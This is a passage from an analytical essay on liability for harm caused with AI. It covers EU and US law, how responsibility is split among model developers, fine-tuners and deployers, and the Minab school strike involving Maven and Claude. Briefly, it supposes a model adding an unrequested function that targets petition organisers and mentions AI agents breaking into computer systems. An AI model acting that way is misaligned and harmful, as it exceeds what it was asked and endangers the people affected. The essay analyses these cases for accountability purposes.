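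Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties for it. The same applies to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts their own name on it. If the contractor turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool that helps police assess how likely someone is to commit a crime, the contractor becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider loses that role for this system but normally has to cooperate by supplying information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

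This rule is sensible because the contractor is the one that knows about the new purpose. But it would probably not apply to the record-matching example. The contractor's product contains code the model wrote, not the model itself, and ordinary matching software does not become an AI system because an AI wrote it. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, an exemption that a security agency would surely claim. The high-risk duties are not yet in force, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

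Teichmann reports that it is unclear how much a company must fine-tune a model before the company counts as the provider of a new one. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is easy to measure, but a small amount of extra training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

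A company that breaks the AI Act may have to pay a fine, but the fine does not compensate the person it injured. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation for harm from products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Member states have until the same date to pass national laws implementing the new directive. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

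The directive treats software, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. She can claim against the manufacturer and the maker of a defective component. If several companies are liable, they are liable jointly and severally. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the manufacturer's instructions.

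Three provisions would help the woman the police arrested by mistake:

- Disclosure: if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- Presumed causation: if the product was defective and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that it caused this one.
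- Excessive difficulty: if the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The company can rebut each presumption. But it cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing out that someone else's act, such as the officer's order, also contributed to the harm.

She would still face two problems. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so she could claim for the beating but not for the arrest alone. Also, under the directive's preamble, "the mere source code of software" is information rather than a product. The contractor's finished program and the model are clearly products, but the courts would have to decide whether the code in the model's reply counts as a component once it is running inside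 the contractor's program.

### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people bring federal product liability claims when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. More recent proposals respond to the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and that the law professor Gabriel Weil has warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable".

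In late September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend that law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of the bill's tests for liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability. The "should have known" standard for developers is constructive knowledge, which is rarely enough to make anyone a criminal accomplice.

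Reports disagree about whether the senators have introduced the bill. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called it "upcoming" on 1 October, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on the same day that they had introduced it. It does not appear to have become law by early December. If it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, the senators will have to start again. The Democrats, who will control both chambers, are preparing their own legislation on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

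One Democratic proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A separate Senate draft from September would instead create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on the draft's final wording, the laws it overrides could include AB 316.

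Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has accused OpenAI of facilitating the Florida State University shooting. In September he proposed that the state apply its existing law on aiding and abetting to companies that develop or deploy autonomous systems, with liability depending on practical control, according to the news site Forkast. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes would face heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring. This is still a proposal, and Florida's next regular legislative session starts in March 2027. If prosecutors still had to prove that someone at the company knew about the crime or wanted it to happen, the change would add little to existing law in cases like the record-matching example.

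The hacking bill would not help the detainees, because the record-matching code doesn't break into anything. Congress is focusing on agents that cause damage themselves, while the model in this example gave help that other people misused.

### Proving which company was responsible

All these rules are harder to apply when several companies have worked on the same model. Suppose one company trained it, a second fine-tuned it for programming, and the contractor used the fine-tuned version, which added the function that puts the petition's organisers first. The model may have added it because the first company's training data included police software, or because the second company trained the model to add features that customers had not requested, or only because of both.

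An investigator could give the same request to the original model and the fine-tuned one. If only the fine-tuned model adds the function, the second company's work caused the difference, though the first company's data may also have been necessary. But the investigator needs access to both versions, and perhaps neither company can explain the result. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how the original builder made it, and the builder may not know who will fine-tune it or why.

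*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software industry group BSA, argues that each company's obligations should fit its role, since developers generally lack information about how other companies use their tools and deployers lack information about training. That is fair to a developer that sells a model and has no further contact with it, but less convincing when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because every request the contractor makes passes through those computers.

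Courts have dealt with similar gaps in evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The injured man could not show whose gun it came from. California's highest court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he had not fired the shot. The same approach could work for the two AI companies, but only if both had been careless. It would be unfair to hold a careful company liable just because it worked on the same model as a careless one.

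### Records of who contributed what

In May 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed "explicit provenance", in which companies create the missing evidence in advance. Throughout an AI agent's development and use, the companies would record which company supplied each part, what each part did and what each company could have known.

They define a party's causal contribution as the difference between two probabilities:

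κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | what happened without the party's decisions)

Suppose the chance of the beatings was 0.9 given everything that happened, and would have been 0.2 if the model had refused and nobody had replaced it. The developer's contribution is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the programmer would have written the code instead, the chance without the model is still 0.9 and the contribution is 0. This is the but-for test expressed in probabilities. Hu and colleagues say that other conditions should stay fixed "where meaningful", so the answer depends on whether it is meaningful to hold the programmer's inactivity fixed.

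This contribution goes into the formula discussed earlier, which gives a party no responsibility for harm it could not reasonably have foreseen from the information it had, or should have had, beforehand. Any party that made a foreseeable contribution must have a share of responsibility above zero. The parties' shares must add up to 1 when combined with a remainder for institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap and didn't.

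These conditions do not determine the exact shares. Suppose the contractor and the developer are the only parties, and each made a foreseeable contribution of 0.7. Their shares must be equal, but the conditions allow both 50% each with nothing for institutions and 30% each with 40% for institutions. Hu and colleagues define the institutions' share only as whatever the parties do not bear, so somebody still has to decide how much blame to assign to institutions such as the regulator.

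Their experiments show that a program can predict from an agent's early steps whether its task is likely to fail. In web-browsing tasks, for example, a badly aimed search about a quarter of the way through was a warning sign, with an estimated failure risk of 0.51. The researchers hold the search tool's developer responsible for that step because it didn't specify the tool's limits. That was their own judgment, since the program only identified the step, and a court might have blamed the user's instructions instead.

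The records would still be useful without the formula. In the record-matching example, they could show whether the model had opened the file containing the comment about the arrest team, which matters more than calculating each party's share precisely.

### Presumptions and pooled funds

When records are missing and nobody can prove what happened, the law can decide who loses. Hilbert proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect. If an AI system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. He argues that the company has the evidence and the victim usually can't get it.

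The presumption applies only once somebody has shown that the system caused the harm, which is often the hardest part when several companies are involved. The EU directive goes further by allowing courts to presume causation as well. Hilbert's version could also be very demanding for general-purpose models. A model that questioned every customer about their lists would be an alternative design that reduced the risk, so a court would have to take the burden on hospitals and banks into account when deciding whether it was a reasonable one. (Hu and colleagues refer to a presumption of fault in the EU's AI Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.)

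When nobody can divide a harm between companies, Hilbert suggests borrowing from three American schemes. Under the Superfund law, companies that contributed to a polluted site must pay to clean it up. Hilbert describes each company as liable for its share unless it proves otherwise, but courts have generally held each liable for the whole cost unless it proves that the harm can be divided. In the second scheme, a tax on every dose of vaccine finances a fund for people with vaccine injuries. Hilbert notes that about 60% of the fund's awards are paid through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. In the third, nuclear operators contribute to shared insurance for accidents.

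A fund financed by a small charge on AI use could pay injured people years before a court identified the right defendant. It would work best for common injuries that are easy to recognise. It would suit the detainees' case poorly, because honest customers would mostly be paying for violence by a foreign state. A flat charge also gives a developer no reason to be careful, since careless competitors pay the same. Basing each company's charge on its record would help. Hilbert intends funds to supplement claims based on fault.

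### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Large companies can afford to keep detailed records more easily than small ones. Hu and colleagues reply that a lack of trust limits the use of AI agents more than a lack of records does, and that cities which prioritised safety and transparency adopted self-driving cars faster. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help a small contractor cover the cost. It seems reasonable to require less record-keeping from a company that makes spelling checkers than from one that sells to police forces.

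Developers will also object that disclosure reveals trade secrets, such as how they train their models. The EU directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and requires courts to protect confidential information, for example by restricting who may see a document. In many cases, a court would have little need for the secrets. To find out whether the model had read the comment, it needs the contractor's conversation with the model, not the training data.

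Privacy is a more difficult objection. Teichmann notes that logs can contain personal data and that AI and data protection authorities need to coordinate their guidance. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for the record-matching example, where a year may pass between the request and the arrests. But if the contractor had pasted part of the petition into its request, a developer that kept the conversation for ten years would hold a list of dissidents all that time, and the agency might steal it or get a court order for it.

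The developer could instead leave the text of each conversation with the customer and keep only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The fingerprint would reveal whether a contractor had edited its copy. It could not restore a deleted copy, so the law would also need to presume that records a company destroyed, despite a duty to keep them, were unfavorable to it.

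## The Minab school strike as a test case

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Staff were phoning parents at the time to collect their children. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Within days, people were blaming AI, and Claude in particular, for the choice of target. The Pentagon's investigation is probably the best record of how the school became a target, but it remains unpublished, so anyone judging Claude's part has to rely on anonymous officials and second-hand accounts.

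### What is known about the strike

Nobody has produced a final count of the dead. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, and Minab's prosecutor counted 156, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives a higher figure of at least 165, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* attributes a count of 168 to Iranian state media. Iranian officials have said at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) puts the toll at about 180.

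President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school is on the same block as a Revolutionary Guards navy base and used to be part of that base. A fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images now show a sports field, play areas and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps a database of possible targets, still labelled the building as military. It passed that label to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, where officers used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates.

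An analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a digital tool not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The Decoder adds that the military used seven-year-old imagery. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, points out that a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. If both reports are right, even the old images showed a school, and either nobody looked at them closely or nobody recognised it.

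Central Command planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a software platform made by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven combines and displays intelligence from many sources, and that Central Command was using 179 of them in 2024. Maven also suggested targets for the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report. The American version runs partly on Claude. In terms of the record-matching example, Anthropic is the developer, Palantir the integrator and Central Command the deployer. Because Maven has many components besides Claude, evidence that Maven did something is not evidence that Claude did it.

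### How the blame moved

Claude was easy to suspect partly because it was already in the news. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". American forces had also reportedly used Claude to plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Defense One (2026) repeated a Pentagon logistics programmer's statement that the department had increased its use of "a Claude-based system". That statement is evidence that the military used Claude, but not that Claude was involved in the school strike.

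Some accounts went much further than the evidence. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about AI incidents. Its entry *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused a fatal targeting error. But the explanation below states that no direct harm has occurred and classifies the event as a hazard rather than an incident. The same explanation appears word for word under an Italian article about Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, so the monitor seems to have merged different stories. The entry lists six articles and describes only one as linking Claude to the deaths. All six date from 18 or 19 March, a week after The New York Times had published a quite different account.

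A second entry, the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), attributes the deaths to Maven's recommendations and does not mention Claude. Both entries carry a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views. But someone who found only the first entry would have a confident answer supported by almost no evidence.

The New York Times report was more cautious. It said that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, and officials thought human error more likely. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that his sources blamed the people who compile target lists and analyse satellite photographs. He wrote that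 Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven, and that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

Other writers contradicted this or contradicted themselves. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear, then says in the next sentence that the school was on an AI-generated target list. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with The New York Times's reporting. Most likely, some writers use "Claude" to mean the whole of Maven.

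In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's review. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility and that Maven included it among its recommended sites for the first day (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Erfan, who also summarises the investigation, adds that some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. No specialist in preventing civilian harm had assessed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts of about 90% to the staff who do that work, which reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one.

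Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blames AI, but his text also lists outdated intelligence and the staff cuts. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. EconoTimes attributes the recommendation to Maven and does not say what Claude contributed, if anything.

Bloomberg's account therefore makes Albergotti's headline look too simple, but it doesn't support the early story about Claude. The mistake began with people and an old database, and Maven apparently passed it on.

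The review could settle more of this. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress have said that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and that Central Command has held it since. Twenty-five senators asked for its release in July (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, *Cortez Masto, Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Report*, 2026). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon would wait until after the midterm elections to release it (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The elections were in November, and the review does not appear to have come out by early December.

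### What Anthropic's chief executive said

In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Bloomberg interviewer that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He called the strike terrible but said it had not violated Anthropic's policies. He thought the military had followed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who doesn't know how the model was used cannot know whether anyone followed that principle.

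The objection is about half right. Amodei had general grounds for thinking that a person approved the strike, even without knowing what the AI model did. American procedure requires human approval of every target, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said in March that humans would always make the final decision.

But those grounds support only the claim that somebody approved the target, not that the person had the time and information to judge it. To know that, Amodei would have needed the details he said Anthropic lacked. The principle gives the people in the building very little protection if any approval satisfies it.

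### Whether Maven or Claude was a cause

The outdated label was a cause of the strike by any of the usual tests of causation. Military experts told Albergotti that a building identified as a school would have come off the target list.

Maven's role is much like the model's in the record-matching example when a programmer was ready to do the job instead. If officers chose the school from Maven's recommendations, both the NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition would normally count the recommendation as a cause of the strike. It may not have been a but-for cause, because planners working without Maven might have picked the site from an older target list. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on one.

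There is not enough evidence to say whether Claude was a cause, because it is not known what, if anything, Claude processed about this building. Its work was a cause if it identified the building as a point of interest or summarised its file, and the choice of target relied on that output. The Pentagon could investigate this by running Maven again on the same data with Claude switched off, much as Shah's replay method investigates other AI agents. If Maven still recommended the school, Claude was not necessary for that recommendation, though an officer might still have relied on one of its summaries.

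Maven's failure to warn is a separate matter. A warning would probably have prevented the strike, but so would a warning from any of the analysts who had reviewed the site. We usually single out someone's failure to act only if preventing the harm was part of their role, and Palantir denies that checking the intelligence was part of Maven's. Palantir's contract and the training it gave officers would be good evidence of whether it was.

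After the strike, according to Erfan, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. So such a function was feasible, but this doesn't prove Palantir should have supplied it earlier. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would make companies afraid to make repairs.

### How large a share

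Suppose any one of four things would have prevented the strike: a corrected database entry, a review by civilian-harm specialists, a proper look at recent images, or a warning from Maven. None of them happened, so each failure was necessary for the strike and has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/4. But the specialists might have relied on the same database entry and approved the target. In that case, their absence made no difference, so its degree of responsibility and Shapley value are both 0, and the other three failures each have a Shapley value of 1/3.

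Nobody outside the investigation can say which version is more accurate, so any percentage for Maven's share, or for Claude's part of that share, would be a guess. We can say that people created the error and that several people and systems failed to correct it when they could have. Maven seems to have been one of those systems. To go further, we would need to know what each missing check would have found.

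### The officers' decision

Someone at Central Command approved the target after Maven recommended it. A three-star commander normally gives this approval, but the public doesn't know who gave it here. The UN mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. This rules out a stray missile but doesn't show that the officers knew the building was a school. If they thought it belonged to the navy, their choice was uninformed, and on Hart and Honoré's principle it does much less to weaken the causal link between whatever misled them and the harm.

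Central Command struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Review of the school could have taken longer than that, because many people review targets at the same time and the school was a fixed site that planners had probably selected well in advance. Albergotti reports that reviewers would also have looked at such targets again in the last day or two before the strike.

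We need to know how long this particular approval took, whether the screen showed the age of the intelligence, and whether the reviewer could have removed the target without trouble. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it. If reviewers did use it, and had recent images, the approval would count for much more and Maven's recommendation for less.

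If they approved the school because Maven had listed it, the approval hardly weakens the link. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) describes how easily this happens. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* displayed an Iranian passenger plane with the icon for a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the icon, including the plane's size, but shot the plane down anyway, killing 290 people. The Brennan Center also warns that relying on AI to select targets can lead to wrong outcomes even when humans make the final decision.

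Crootof concludes that we should blame the Pentagon's process for choosing targets and not the AI. That seems right about who has to answer for the deaths, because the Pentagon designed the process and dismissed the people whose job was to catch such mistakes. But the software may still have contributed, because a badly designed process may be what allows a software recommendation to result in a strike.

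### Who knew, and who should have known

The UN mission found that the United States had acted recklessly and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", according to the news article *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. If an officer saw that the intelligence was years old and went ahead without checking it, that fits the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness. If nobody noticed its age, gross negligence may be a better description, at least in the Code's terms. The public evidence doesn't establish which happened.

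The mission was judging a government and its forces, not software. Whether Claude did anything wrong depends on what was in its input. These are four possibilities, and no published evidence favours any of them:

| What Claude might have done | Was it a cause of the strike? | Was it at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| It processed nothing about the site | No, unless through the pace of the campaign | No |
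| It summarised a file that called the building a naval facility and contained nothing to suggest otherwise | Yes, if the choice of target relied on the summary | Probably not |
| It summarised files that included the analyst's 2019 note and left the note out | Yes, if reviewers relied on the summary and would have acted on the note | Yes, it was careless |
| It listed the building as a point of interest, though its input included recent images of the playground | Yes, if the choice of target relied on the list | Probably, if it could interpret such images |

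The most important unknown is whether Maven had access to the analyst's note. The tool that held the note had no link to the official target database, but Maven collects data from many sources, and nobody has said publicly whether that tool was one of them. If it was, Maven or Claude may have had the information that would have saved the school. Otherwise, a model inside Maven may have had information as poor as the officers' was. The school was also easy to find on the public internet, but that counts against Claude only if it had access to the internet or to a copy of the relevant pages.

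Anthropic seems not to have known about this target. Its lack of access is not wilful blindness, because a classified system excludes most outsiders whether or not they want to look. Anthropic would have come closer to wilful blindness if its staff had suspected that officers were using Claude's output without checking it, and had avoided asking.

Constructive knowledge is easier to argue for. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Washington Post he had warned since the project's early days that its biggest challenge was supplying it with current and accurate data. A reasonable company supplying software for choosing targets would have asked what happens when the data is old. This argument applies most strongly to Palantir, which built the system around that data. For Anthropic, the argument's strength depends on how much the company knew before the war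 about Claude's part in targeting.

### Whether the companies were accomplices

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, but no court has ruled on this. If the strike was an honest mistake, there was probably no crime for anyone to assist. Crootof notes that nobody is criminally liable for acts in war unless somebody acted wilfully.

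Even if the mission is right, a criminal case would almost certainly fail because of the companies' state of mind. Nothing published suggests that anyone at Palantir or Anthropic knew there was a school on the list, let alone wanted to hit it. Evidence that a company had been warned would matter most. If an employee had learned in February that Central Command was approving old targets without checking them, and the company had carried on as before, its help would be much harder to defend, though this might still not satisfy a rule that requires purpose.

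Moral complicity has a lower threshold. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a company is complicit if it contributed to a wrong and should have known that it was doing so, which here depends on the same evidence about old data. Kutz bases complicity on participation instead. Palantir supplied a system for planning the war, so it took part in the campaign in a way that the model in the record-matching example did not take part in the arrests. Anthropic also took part, though less directly and during a public dispute with its customer. But whether taking part made them complicit depends on whether the campaign, or the way the military ran it, was wrong, and we can't learn that by studying the software.

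The families may get nothing, however much the model contributed. According to Crootof, the American government protects its military contractors from product liability, and neither American nor international law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war.

### Responsibility for the speed of the campaign

The evidence that AI sped up the whole campaign is much stronger than the evidence that it chose the school. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April. After three weeks, it was striking 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Cooper said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. Two people familiar with the system told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together were speeding up the campaign, so Claude's contribution to its speed is reasonably well supported.

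More targets mean more mistakes if the error rate stays the same. Suppose one target in 1,000 is a mistake like the school, and that without AI the military would have struck 5,000 targets in the same period instead of 13,000. AI would then account for eight of the 13 mistakes. The Minab school probably wasn't one of those eight, because it stood beside a naval base and was on the list for the first day, so a smaller campaign might well have included it.

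Speed could also have contributed to this strike. Erfan reports that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. If a reviewer planned to compare recent images of the Minab site but ran out of time, the pace was a cause of these deaths. Any software that made that pace possible would then have contributed too, and that could include Claude even if it never processed any text about the school. The unpublished review may show whether a check was dropped for lack of time.

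But commanders decided how to use the time the software saved. They could have struck the same number of targets as in earlier wars and checked each one more carefully. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, which may be true if the people in charge want rigour. The companies could foresee that a military at war would prefer more targets, so they bear some responsibility for offering the speed, but the officers who set the pace bear more. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).
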